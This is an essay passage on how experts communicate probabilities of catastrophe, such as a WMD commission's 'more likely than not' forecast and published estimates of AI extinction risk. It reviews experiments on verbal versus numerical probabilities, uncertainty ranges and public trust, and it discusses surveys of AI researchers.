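The separate table helped little because so few people looked at it. Even in an experiment about what the words meant, fewer than half of the people given the link clicked on it, and those who did used the table for only two of the eight sentences on average. If a commission defined "more likely than not" in an appendix, most readers would probably never see the definition. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* describes a later experiment that tested NATO's scale on 1,202 people. They understood the forecasts better when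 they saw a numerical range, with or without the word, than when they saw the word alone.

Readers who misunderstand a probability term can underestimate the danger as well as overestimate it. Budescu's readers put "likely" at 54% on average, although the IPCC uses it for at least 66%, and "unlikely" at 44%, although the IPCC uses it for at most 33%. They underestimated the probable events and overestimated the improbable ones. Wintle's participants put "likely" at 73% and "unlikely" at 29%, both inside the US ranges. But they also erred towards the middle at the ends of the scale, giving "almost no chance" a higher figure than the official 1–5% and "almost certainly" a lower one than the official 95–99%.

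If an analyst follows the US rules and writes that there is "almost no chance" of a mass-casualty attack, readers may therefore overestimate the probability, even though the phrase sounds dismissive. Readers also disagreed more about what negative words meant. Their best guesses for "unlikely" and "very unlikely" had a standard deviation of about 21 points, compared with 13 for "likely" and "very likely".

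In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (2015), Ho, Budescu and colleagues built scales for probability words from the way people already use them. Readers understood these scales better than those of the IPCC and of US and British intelligence. So readers misunderstand the official scales partly through carelessness and partly because the organisations chose ranges that don't match ordinary usage.

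Neither Budescu nor Wintle tested "more likely than not" in their sentences, so their results don't apply directly to the commission's statement. But CNN and The Hill changed the phrase to "likely", and if their readers were like Wintle's participants, many of them took it to mean about 73%. If a commissioner signed the report believing 51%, those readers would have overestimated the commissioner's estimate by more than 20 points, far more because of the headline writers' choice of word than because of the severity effect.

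### Forecasts with and without evidence

In the closest test of this question, people who saw a probability estimate without the evidence rated the danger slightly lower than people who saw both. A critic of unsupported forecasts might expect the opposite, because readers who aren't shown the evidence can't see how weak it is. In *Communicating Risk in Intelligence Forecasts*, Dieckmann (2007) had 305 people in Oregon each read an invented intelligence report that put the chance of a bomb attack on a government building in Washington at either 5% or 20%. Some saw only a summary with this estimate, while others first read a narrative of the evidence for the plot. All then rated the risk from 0 to 10.

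| | Chance of 5% | Chance of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Summary only | 4.08 | 5.04 |
| Evidence and summary | 4.99 | 5.28 |

Adding the evidence, a page of narrative, raised the average rating by about 0.6 points, about as much as making the bombing four times as likely. Both effects were small, and each cell of the table contains fewer than 80 people, but it is odd that they were so similar.

The stated chance also seems to have mattered less once people had read the narrative evidence. The 20% group rated the risk almost a full point higher than the 5% group without the narrative, but only 0.3 points higher with it. Some of that difference could be chance, but Dieckmann similarly concluded from all his studies that the narrative affected people's perceptions more than the stated likelihood did. A commission that published its reasons as a vivid account of terrorists' plans might therefore make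 readers more worried and less attentive to the stated chance.

A report that described the evidence for a plot but left out the probability would avoid a dubious figure but create another problem, because readers would supply their own figures, and these would differ enormously. In a preliminary study, Dieckmann gave 17 graduate students four reports without probabilities and asked for the lowest and highest reasonable probability of each attack. For the report on a threatened railway in Chicago, the highest reasonable figure averaged 28%. Across the reports, some students gave ranges like 20% to 70%, while others gave 0 to 0.01%.

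Dieckmann also varied how the reports expressed the chance. Some gave a single percentage, and others added a low and a high estimate, for example 5% with a range from 1% to 10%. Among people who saw only the summary, the average risk rating was about the same with a range (4.32) as without one (4.30). Among those who read the evidence, it was 5.12 with a range and 4.80 without. The range didn't lower the ratings in either group, but it is still worth including because it shows how uncertain the estimate is.

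Words did worst at conveying the difference between the two chances. Among people who read the evidence, those who saw "highly unlikely" rated the risk higher (5.67) than those who saw "fairly unlikely" (5.05), though the first phrase means a smaller chance. These groups had only 18 and 20 members, so the reversal may be an accident, but across the whole experiment the two phrases produced no substantial difference in perceived risk.

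The same forecast can alarm some readers more than others, depending on how good they are with numbers. In *The use of narrative evidence and explicit likelihood by decisionmakers*, Dieckmann, Slovic and Peters (2009) found that more numerate people relied more on the stated probability, while less numerate people focused on the narrative and saw more risk overall.

These results don't settle whether a commission should show its analysis. Dieckmann modelled his reports on the briefings that intelligence agencies give the president, and those briefings omit much of the analysts' reasoning. His readers got more evidence of a threat, but no assumptions or calculations to check. A version of Bunn's model that showed each guess might have had the opposite effect.

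The measure is also ambiguous, because a rating of risk from 0 to 10 can rise if an attack seems more probable or if it seems more harmful. Dieckmann's table therefore can't show how much the evidence changed people's estimates of the probability of an attack. *The narrative bias revisited*, a study of how people learn from stories about individual cases, found that its results depended partly on whether participants gave a probability or rated a risk.

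None of these experiments gave one group a "more likely than not" forecast with its derivation and another group the same forecast without it. Other findings make it plausible that such unsupported statements lead readers to overestimate a danger, but no direct experiment has confirmed it. Researchers could test it without much difficulty by giving all participants a forecast that has a published model behind it, showing the model to only half of them, and asking everyone for a probability, a level of confidence and a view on what the government should spend.

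### Does a number look too scientific?

Some officials prefer words to numbers because they fear that readers will assume a number was calculated and trust it too much. Some evidence supports this concern. Teigen notes in a review that people tend to take numbers as a sign of expertise, and often take a high stated probability as a sign that the speaker knows the subject. But he also cites evidence that people trust exact predictions less in fields they consider unpredictable, such as the weather.

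In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested how stating probabilities in words or numbers affects decisions. Their participants were 407 national security officials, most of them military officers, and a much larger sample of the American public. Each person read stories about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and aid to a foreign army, with probabilities given either in words, such as "likely", or in numbers, such as 65%. They then rated their support for acting, and for waiting to gather more information, on seven-point scales.

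In the public sample, numbers lowered support for acting by an average of 0.45 points. In a first group of 208 officials, the drop was only 0.10, which could easily be chance. In a second group of 199, who read only about the hostage rescue, average support for acting fell from 5.33 to 4.52 and support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11. These results are strong evidence against the fear that numbers look too scientific and so push people into rash decisions.

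The public's support may have fallen partly because people take the words to mean a higher probability than the authors intend. The experimenters replaced "likely" with 65%, but Wintle's participants read "likely" as 73% when they saw it in a report. A reader who moves from 73% to 65% should become a little more cautious. This is probably not the full explanation, since support also fell in the version where analysts saw an "even chance" that the hostages were at the site, and most people read that phrase as 50%.

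The finding is encouraging but only indirectly relevant to reports that warn of catastrophe. The officials were judging whether to take a risky action, and they became more cautious. With a terrorism forecast, caution could mean either spending money on vaccines at once or asking for better evidence first. The experiment also compared verbal estimates with numerical ones and gave neither group the reasoning behind them.

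In a second experiment, the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman (not the Cato critic of the same surname) and colleagues asked participants to estimate probabilities, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. People who answered in numbers expressed more unjustified certainty than those who chose from a list of words, especially if they were poor estimators. Friedman later studied 1,894 national security officials and reported that two minutes of training significantly improved their performance (*The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, 2025). If the officials a commission interviews are overconfident, readers who correctly understand its figure and believe it can still overestimate the danger.

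### Messages about AI extinction

Another worry about AI warnings is that stories about extinction draw attention away from the harm AI already does. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in 2025. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on humanlike descriptions of AI, they found that individual readers of such stories became more concerned about catastrophic risks but no less concerned about current harms.

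The result shows that the messages increase concern, but it can't show that they mislead, because that depends on how large the risk is. If people began with too little concern, the messages may have brought them closer to the truth. The review also points out that attention can be scarce in institutions even if it isn't in individual minds. A ministry with a fixed budget for AI safety may have to choose between work on extinction risk and work on present harms, whatever its staff worry about.

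A survey at a Harvard University event in March 2026 comes closer to measuring changes in probability. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes, then discussed counterarguments with the physicist Greg Kestin for 35 minutes and took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed the same survey before and after the event.

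The main question was how likely AI advances would be to cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies could proceed largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, and the average from about 51% to 57%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 did not change it.

The shift depended on how much people already knew.

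| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

People who had heard the arguments before had less to learn from hearing them again, so their estimates would probably change less even if everybody reasoned well. The table therefore does not establish that newcomers are easily swayed and experts are not. The drop among experts comes from just two people.

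Confidence also rose, most of all among people with little prior familiarity. Kestin and Soares take the link between higher confidence and changed estimates as evidence that people had updated their beliefs. That may be right, but an hour with a persuasive speaker can make someone more certain without making them more accurate. A sceptical speaker given the same hour might have shifted the newcomers' estimates just as far in the other direction.

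The survey has no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of answering the same questions twice in a room full of people who had just heard a warning. Kestin and Soares acknowledge possible social pressure, which anonymous answers reduce but don't remove. A comparison group like the one in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) would help. That survey randomly assigned AI experts to read either one of several warnings about technology or a WIRED article about AI that didn't mention existential risk.

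The audience had also chosen to attend a talk about extinction. Their median estimate was already around 50% before the talk. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers a similar question, without the assumption of unimpeded development, and their median was 5%. This difference does not show that the audience overestimated the risk by 45 points, because the questions differed, AI had advanced a great deal in between, and the researchers may have been wrong.

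The questionnaire labelled the 60–80% band "more likely than not" and the 40–60% band "roughly a coin flip". Someone who put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 55% thought it more likely than not, but would have had to tick "roughly a coin flip". If a newspaper reported that the typical attendee left thinking AI catastrophe was "more likely than not", readers could not tell that the phrase meant at least 60%.

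The Harvard audience also heard an hour of arguments and objections, which limits how far the survey results apply to expert reports. They are weak evidence of how people respond to a bare figure in a press release. People who saw only the figure might change their views less, because they had no reasons to find persuasive, or more, because they had heard no objections.

### Inflated threats and ignored warnings

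Scholars of threat inflation study how governments use public fear, which survey experiments rarely capture. Their central case is the 2003 Iraq war. Kaufmann argued that the Bush administration could exaggerate the Iraqi threat because it controlled the intelligence and because Americans give presidents special authority on matters of war. Outsiders who doubted the claims could not check them.

Friedman and colleagues suggest how missing analysis may have contributed to the invasion of Iraq. Before the invasion, officials gave the impression of having reliable intelligence that Saddam Hussein was developing weapons of mass destruction, when the judgments depended on circumstantial evidence and questionable informants. If officials had made clear how weak this evidence was, they argue, even leaders who still thought the weapons programme was likely might have found it harder to justify a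 war. No experiment can confirm this historical argument, but it identifies a harm that the studies of probability words miss, which is that readers can have the right probability in mind and still be far too sure of it.

The 2026 review cites a related argument about AI by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who think that influential governance agendas can make documented social, economic and environmental harms less visible. Hoes and Gilardi's finding about individual readers doesn't address this argument, which concerns the risks that institutions choose to study and regulate.

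The reply to this concern is that people in charge often ignore warnings that turn out to be right. Before the Challenger accident, NASA's managers thought the shuttle was far safer than their engineers did. About six months before the Three Mile Island accident, reviewers complained that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had neglected a finding about that kind of accident. On this view, people who write calm, carefully qualified reports should worry more about being ignored than about causing a panic. Teigen makes a milder version of the point, noting that the public may need strong language to notice a severe hazard, as with tobacco warnings.

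Both sides choose their examples in hindsight. People remember ignored warnings that were followed by disaster and forget the many that were not. Critics of threat inflation pick cases in which the danger turned out to be small or absent. To find out which error is more common, someone would have to collect warnings before the outcomes were known, record how governments responded, and then count how often each error occurred. Even that would be difficult for catastrophes, because so few happen.

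The same warning can alarm the public too much and still be neglected by officials. The WMD Commission's forecast got wide and sometimes exaggerated coverage, yet the commission later gave the government failing grades. Stating a higher probability might not have helped much. In Dieckmann's experiment, raising the stated chance of a bombing from 5% to 20% changed readers' ratings by barely half a point on a scale from 0 to 10, so an author who exaggerates a probability to get attention may lose accuracy and gain very little attention.

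## Can a probability be stated without raising alarm?

A big enough danger will alarm people however calmly an expert describes it, and it should. If the evidence supported a 51% chance that terrorists would destroy a city within five years, a reader who stayed calm would have misunderstood the estimate. A more sensible aim is for readers to be as worried as the evidence warrants, which is roughly what Harman wanted when she asked for information without terror. An expert body can try to do this by separating its estimate from its call for action, so that readers can accept one and reject the other.

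### Informing without persuading

In a 2007 article about climate change, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff called for "nonpersuasive communication", in which experts give people the facts that bear on their decisions and leave the decisions to them. Curry (2011), in *Communicating Uncertain Climate Risks*, quotes his later statement that the goal is to "help people understand the state of the science" relevant to their choices. The commission's sentence does not help a hospital director who needs the chance of an anthrax attack nearby to decide whether to stock antibiotics, or a senator who needs to compare the chances of biological and nuclear attacks to divide a budget.

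Experts also need to find out what their readers already believe. In *Informing public perceptions about climate change*, Wong-Parodi and Bruine de Bruin say that experts have an ethical need to communicate with the public but may break the rules of good communication without realising it. They favour the "mental models" approach, in which researchers compare experts' understanding with the audience's, write a message to fill the gaps, and test it on readers. Such a test could have shown the commissioners whether people thought "weapon of mass destruction" included a single letter.

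In 2020 Michael Blastland and colleagues published five rules in the same spirit:

- Inform people rather than persuade them.
- Offer balance, but not false balance.
- Disclose uncertainties.
- State the quality of the evidence.
- Warn readers about misinformation before they meet it.

The five rules came from ethics, professional experience and research on individual parts of the advice. Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022) tested all five together in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*. They rewrote official messages promoting COVID-19 vaccines or a new nuclear power plant so that the messages followed the rules. British adults who had not yet had a vaccine trusted the original, persuasive version and the balanced rewrite about equally (5.28 and 5.39 out of 7). In the nuclear power study, the 1,034 participants trusted the balanced version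 slightly more (4.92 against 4.70).

People who were already sceptical of vaccines or nuclear power trusted the balanced version more. Only the strongest supporters of vaccination, about 14% of that sample, found the persuasive version slightly more trustworthy. These results may not apply to warnings, because both persuasive messages encouraged people to accept something, whereas the commission was trying to worry them. If they do apply, a commission that wants to convince its critics has the most to gain from a balanced report.

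Balance may also have a drawback. Readers of the balanced nuclear message trusted it more than readers of the persuasive one did, but they supported the new plant less. The experiment can't show whether the persuasive text raised support or the balanced text lowered it. In the vaccine study, the two groups were equally willing to get vaccinated.

### Splitting the event and adding numbers

The most useful change to the commission's sentence would be to give each level of severity its own probability, since Sokolski said the forecast covered anything from a letter to a nuclear explosion. Related experiments suggest why the worst case needs a number. In *How much will the sea level rise*, Juanchich and Sirota showed people a range of projections and asked them to complete sentences such as "It is unlikely that the sea level will rise … inches". People chose an extreme outcome in 59% of the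 verbal predictions and tended to overestimate its chance. In an earlier experiment the two researchers describe, people called an outcome "unlikely" when it had never occurred in the data, then gave it a 20% chance.

A commission that calls a nuclear attack "unlikely" may lead readers to assume a much higher probability than it intended. Juanchich and Sirota advise forecasters to say whether they are predicting a minimum or a maximum. "An attack that kills at least 100 people" is clearer than "a major attack" because it specifies the minimum number of deaths.

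When a report pairs a probability word with a number, readers seem to rely only on the number. The evidence comes from the experiment on NATO's scale mentioned earlier, in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021). Participants read an intelligence forecast that half of a group of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive, or would die, with the chance given as a word, a numerical range, or both.

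| Format | Best guess inside NATO's range | Best guess of about 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Word only | 40% | 37% |
| Word and range | 69% | 9% |
| Range only | 69% | 6% |

People who saw only a word gave a median answer of about 50% for both "likely" and "unlikely". Many of them may have meant they didn't know. If the commission's members meant 51–60%, they could therefore have printed that range instead of "more likely than not" without making the forecast harder to understand.

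### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Experts often worry that people will stop trusting them if they admit how little they know. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) found that this depends on how they admit it. In four online experiments with 4,249 people, adding a numerical range lowered trust in a number by only 0.15 standard deviations, while a vague caveat, such as "could be somewhat higher or lower", lowered it by 0.55. The range had no clear effect on trust in the people who produced the number, but the caveat reduced it slightly.

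The researchers then ran an experiment on the live BBC News website. Some readers saw that unemployment had risen to 3.9%, and others saw "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". The 1,531 survey respondents trusted the figure and the statisticians about as much with the range as without it.

People might react differently to uncertainty about the future than to uncertainty about a present fact such as unemployment. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, tested this in Britain during the pandemic. Some participants read a forecast of about 591 COVID-19 deaths a day, with a range of 371 to 1,081, and others read about current deaths. Across both kinds of figure, trust in the number averaged 4.23 out of 7 with a range, 4.12 with no mention of uncertainty, and 3.76 with a vague caveat. None of the formats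 significantly changed trust in the source. However, the researchers also cite a study in which a range around predicted deaths reduced people's general trust in scientists.

Averages can hide differences between readers. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of this research, describes studies in which 25% to 49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

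On this evidence, a commission would do better to print "51%, with a plausible range of 20% to 80%" than to say that its estimate is uncertain. However, these experiments put ranges around counts and rates, and a range around the probability of a single event is harder to interpret because readers must imagine being unsure about a chance. Readers may also overlook how wide a range is. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range around an unemployment figure, people's sense of how uncertain it was did not change significantly. A commission with a very wide range should therefore also say in words that the evidence barely narrows the answer.

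### Both outcomes and both futures

Printing the 49% chance of no attack beside the 51% chance of one takes a single clause, and Teigen suggests that balanced communication may require alternating between such complementary frames. Doing so probably helps more with what readers do with the probability, as the experiment on migraine treatment suggested, than with how they interpret it. In Mandel and Irwin's experiment, people's estimates did not detectably differ between forecasts about civilians surviving and forecasts about civilians dying.

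Because the commission's warning has an "unless", it needs a different pair of figures, one for the chance of an attack if governments carry on as they are and one for the chance if they act. Allison gives such a pair in two charts that illustrate an argument by the investor Warren Buffett. If the chance of nuclear terrorism is 10% a year, the chance of at least one attack in 50 years is 99.5%. If governments cut the yearly chance to 1%, the 50-year chance falls to 39.5%. The figures are hypothetical, but readers can see from them how much the action would achieve, which they can't see from a warning with an "unless". An author who gives both figures also commits to a claim about the policy, which critics can dispute separately from the claim about the danger.

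### Familiar risks

Comparisons with everyday dangers can make a small probability easier to grasp, but they can also mislead. Allison reports that tree limbs and other falling objects have killed 100 times as many Americans as terrorists have since the attacks of 2001, and that car accidents kill about 39,000 a year. These figures put ordinary terrorism in perspective but are of little use for judging nuclear terrorism, because an average over years without a nuclear attack doesn't show how bad one would be.

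Including the possible catastrophe in an average doesn't fully solve the problem. A 1 in 200 chance over five years of an attack that kills 100,000 people averages out to 100 deaths a year, far fewer than die in car accidents. Yet a government can absorb 100 scattered deaths a year far more easily than the loss of 100,000 people in a day. The executive summary of the Reactor Safety Study used such comparisons to make reactors look safe. A safer comparison matches only the probability. For instance, 1 in 200 is slightly more than the chance of tossing eight heads in a row.

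### Keeping the advice separate

Probability words can imply advice. In *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019), 601 people read a financial adviser's forecast about a share price. When the adviser called a rise "unlikely", people thought the forecast conveyed a recommendation more clearly than a probability. When the adviser said "about a 25% chance", they thought the reverse. The difference was weaker for "likely", which is closer to the commission's phrase, and the experiment was about money rather than catastrophe.

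Collins and Mandel conclude that experts should give forecasts in numbers and make their recommendations openly, with reasons. If the commission had done so, a senator could have agreed that laboratories need better security while doubting that an attack was more likely than not. Keeping the forecast separate from the recommendation also lets experts argue for a policy as passionately as they like without having to raise the probability.

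### The commission's sentence as a table

The table below rewrites the commission's forecast using most of these techniques. All the figures are fictional. Each row gives the chance that the named outcome is the worst to happen anywhere in the world by the end of 2013, so the rows add up to 100%. The table leaves out large chemical and radiological attacks for brevity.

| Worst outcome | If governments carry on as now | Plausible range | If governments act decisively |
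|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 49% | 20–80% | 50.25% |
| Small attack, fewer than 100 deaths | 48.5% | 19–75% | 48.5% |
| Biological attack, at least 100 deaths | 2% | 0.2–8% | 1% |
| Nuclear explosion | 0.5% (1 in 200) | 0.05–3% | 0.25% |

The second column adds up to a 51% chance of some attack, so the original sentence is still true. But readers can now see that nearly all of the 51% comes from small attacks, and that even the high estimates for the two catastrophes are far below 50%.

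They can also see what the recommended policies would achieve. In this example, decisive action halves the chance of each catastrophe, but the chance of any attack falls only from 51% to 49.75%. If governments instead screened the mail and halved the chance of a small attack, the total would fall to about 27%, but the catastrophes would be as likely as before. A government trying to lower the commission's headline figure would therefore wrongly choose to screen the mail.

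The rows with the smallest probabilities matter most. Suppose that a small attack kills 5 people, the biological attack 10,000 and the nuclear explosion 100,000. Multiplying each death toll by the event's probability gives about 2 expected deaths from the small attack, 200 from the biological attack and 500 from the nuclear explosion. The nuclear explosion accounts for 71% of the total, although its probability is only 1 in 200. This calculation is a better argument for guarding uranium than the phrase "more likely than not", and it doesn't exaggerate the risk.

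Even with a table, a newspaper could print only the 51%, or only the word "nuclear". A table is also harder to remember than a sentence, and Lieberman might not have read it aloud to the Senate. But a reader who doubted a headline could check it against the table, whereas readers of the original had nothing more precise to look up.

### Does the exact number matter?

Some people on both sides of the argument over nuclear terrorism think the exact probability is unimportant. Jeffrey Lewis, in *More Nuclear Terrorism*, quotes an online debate in which Michael Levi wrote that "even a small chance of catastrophe is worth worrying about" and Allison saw no point in quibbling "over percentage points". Lewis wondered what they were arguing about. Allison still thought the exact probability unimportant in 2018, when he played down the difference between 51% and 15%.

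Allison (2009), in *A Response to the Nuclear Terrorism Skeptics*, draws a lesson from the Cold War, when policymakers thought nuclear war was unlikely but resolved to do everything feasible to prevent it because it would be so catastrophic. He adds that risk equals likelihood times consequences. These two ideas treat likelihood differently. If governments should do everything feasible whatever the odds, likelihood has no role, but in the formula, a tenfold drop in likelihood makes the risk ten times smaller.

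The formula can be used to test Allison's claim. If a nuclear explosion would cost $3 trillion, in line with the Long Beach estimate he cited in 2008, the expected loss over ten years is $3 trillion multiplied by the probability of an explosion in that period. A government that cares only about expected cost should pay up to half the expected loss for a programme that halves the risk, and up to a tenth for one that cuts the risk by a tenth.

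| Chance over ten years | Expected loss | Worth paying to halve the risk | Worth paying to cut it by a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | $1,530 billion | $765 billion | $153 billion |
| 15% | $450 billion | $225 billion | $45 billion |
| 0.1% | $3 billion | $1.5 billion | $0.3 billion |

Allison is right about cheap, effective measures. A $10 billion programme that halves the risk is worth far more than it costs if the risk is 51% or 15%, but at 0.1% it costs more than six times what it is worth. The difference between 51% and 15% also matters for a weaker or more expensive measure. For example, a $100 billion programme that cuts the risk by a tenth is worth buying at 51% but not at 15%.

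The probability still matters when the estimated damage is higher. If the government counts deaths as well as money and decides that the loss is ten times greater, every figure in the table rises tenfold, and a 51% risk still justifies 510 times as much spending as a 0.1% risk. A government also can't do everything feasible about every possible catastrophe, because it can't spend the same money on both nuclear security and pandemics. Lewis similarly says that probability models are useful only for working out how best to allocate resources. He quotes Bunn, who adds that a systematic approach helps people find where they disagree and what information would reduce the disagreement.

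There is a better way to use Allison's argument, which is to publish the probability at which a policy starts to be worthwhile:

break-even probability = cost / (loss × share of the risk removed)

For the $10 billion programme, the break-even probability is 10 / (3,000 × 0.5), or about 0.7% over ten years. Allison, Bunn and Lewis all put the risk well above that, so they could support the programme without agreeing on a figure. Mueller could still oppose it, and his reason would be clear. A commission that published a break-even figure could make its case without claiming that an attack was more likely than not. It would still have to defend its estimates of the cost, the damage and the programme's effect, but experts can often estimate a programme's cost much better than the chance of an attack.

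### When alarm leads to useful action

A calm report can also cause readers to miss a real emergency, for example by burying it in a table. When people have to act within hours, as before a hurricane, clear instructions may be more useful than a careful estimate. Collins and Mandel note that people in extreme situations might prefer advice to probabilities, but they leave the question to future research. They also suggest that vague statements about a threat might increase people's fear without showing them what to do.

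Research on fear appeals, messages that try to change behaviour by frightening people, offers some support for raising alarm. Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled the results of 127 papers in 2015 and found that such messages had a modest positive effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour. The messages worked better when they also told people they could do something about the danger. Much of this research concerns health, where people can act on a warning by quitting smoking, for example, but newspaper readers could do very little about the security of Russian uranium or American laboratories.

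The evidence on climate messaging is less consistent. Big Think's *Study Finds That Fear Won’t Don’t Do It* describes a study by Berkeley researchers and concludes that messages should focus less on the threat and more on realistic solutions, because focusing only on the danger may make people disbelieve it. But Issues in Science and Technology's *Sciences, Publics, Politics* describes a study in which presenting climate action as good for health or the economy did not change attitudes. The researchers recommended that campaigns keep stressing the environmental risks of inaction. The article also reports that in health campaigns, framing the same choice as a gain or a loss had little or no effect. The choice between a frightening frame and a hopeful one may therefore matter less than communicators expect.

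None of these findings justifies raising a probability. A fear appeal succeeds if people act, even on a false belief, so its success doesn't show that its figures were right. A commission can instead convey urgency in its recommendations by stating which official should act, by when, and what the consequences of delay would be.

The right appeal also depends on the reader. Sandman (2009), writing about global warming, distinguishes people who don't care about a danger from people who deny it because it frightens them or threatens the way they see the world. Stronger warnings may make the first group care, but the second group is already upset, and frightening them more could deepen their denial. A commission could write a different appeal for each group and give both the same probabilities.

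## Where do published probabilities of AI catastrophe come from?

Many probabilities of AI catastrophe were published as interview remarks, questionnaire answers or forecasting contest entries, with less planning than a commission can put into the wording of its estimate. Others come from step-by-step arguments, and some now come from AI systems. The supporting reasons range from several pages to none. The figures also refer to different events and deadlines.

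### Personal figures

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has put the probability of AI catastrophe at 10% to 20%. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists his figure with about 20% from Elon Musk, 10% to 25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, gave no number but thought doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". The list gives no time frame for the estimates. Axios also notes that some people mean only extinction by "doom", while others include the collapse of civilisation or loss of human control over society.

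Amodei gave his figure on a podcast in October 2023. *What's the risk of AI causing human extinction?*, a collection of such statements, quotes him estimating the chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation". A plague that killed hundreds of millions of people would fit that description, and a permanent world dictatorship might too. Citing the figure as his probability of extinction therefore turns it into a much stronger claim.

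Hinton has given his own probability of AI catastrophe, but he told CNN that anybody who gives one "is really just making a wild guess". In a later BBC interview, quoted in Harford's *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), he called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate. These remarks are consistent, because someone can think that 10% is a guess and that 0% would be a worse one, but the number is still a guess despite Hinton's knowledge of neural networks.

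Retelling adds further errors. Yampolskiy's figure is 99.99% in Axios but 99% in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. Humanity's chance of avoiding catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 under the first figure and 1 in 100 under the second. The collection that quotes Amodei also lists an estimate of "unlikely" for Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, beside a remark that "we need to be careful" with powerful technologies. The site labels "unlikely" as its editors' estimate, but the remark contains no probability.

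Some personal figures come with a deadline, such as the more than 10% "within the next decade" that the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger gave in September 2026. Even then, a personal figure is better evidence of what the person believes than of how large the risk is. It is useful to know that the head of a leading AI company sees a substantial chance of disaster, but readers can't check how he got 10% or 25% from what he knows.

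### Surveys of AI researchers

A large survey at least does not depend on which famous person a journalist asked. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) collected answers in autumn 2023 from 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals. They put three versions of a question about extinction to different randomly chosen groups to see how much the wording mattered.

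| What AI might cause | People | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

As in Lugar's survey, a minority of very high answers pulls the mean far above the median, so a newspaper can truthfully report that AI researchers put the risk at 5% (the median) or at 16% (the mean). The median describes the typical respondent, while the mean also depends on how high the highest answers are.

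In the last row, people who were asked the narrower question gave higher probabilities on average. This is illogical, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more probable than extinction by AI in general. Each person saw only one version of the question, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the gap of about three points between the means is larger than chance would usually produce in groups of this size. The 2022 survey had the same pattern, with means of 15.7% for the broader question and 20.5% for the narrower one. The narrower estimates are probably higher because naming a cause makes the outcome easier to imagine.

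A fourth question gave the opposite result. All respondents had to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and divide 100% among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. Extremely bad outcomes, "e.g. human extinction", got a median of 5% but a mean of only 9%. One would expect a mean of at least 16%, because the category is broader than extinction and respondents had to assume very powerful AI. People seem to give a disaster a lower probability when they must also assign part of the same 100% to good outcomes.

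Only 15% of the invited researchers took part. If people who worry about AI are more likely to respond, the results will be too high. Grace and colleagues tried to prevent this by describing the survey vaguely and paying $50, and their checks found no large bias. They are more concerned about the effects of wording. The combined forecast gave an even chance by 2047 when they asked when machines would outperform humans at all *tasks*, but by 2116 when they asked about all *occupations*.

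These also may not be the right experts to ask. *Why do Experts Disagree* finds that many people highly skilled in machine learning have had little contact with the main ideas of AI safety. In Grace and colleagues' data, respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities. The arguments may convince people who study them, or people who already find the danger plausible may spend more time thinking about it.

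The survey reports its questions, sample and spread of answers, but not why any of the 1,321 respondents chose 5% rather than 1% or 20%.

### The one-in-five figure

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. The experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk but estimated severity only for those in their own field. For each of these, they divided their probability among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, between late 2025 and late 2030.

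The averages for the catastrophic level were highest for dangerous AI capabilities (21.5%) and for weapons and cyberattacks (21.0%). "Catastrophic" meant any one of more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale harm to things like democracy. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these thresholds may not be equally bad, and that experts may have concentrated on whichever was easiest to picture.

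Both figures are conditional on "business as usual", in which companies and governments continue their existing practices but add no new measures against AI risks. If they instead take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions, both figures fall to about 12%. Saeri and colleagues did not define these precautions, so the experts may have had quite different policies in mind.

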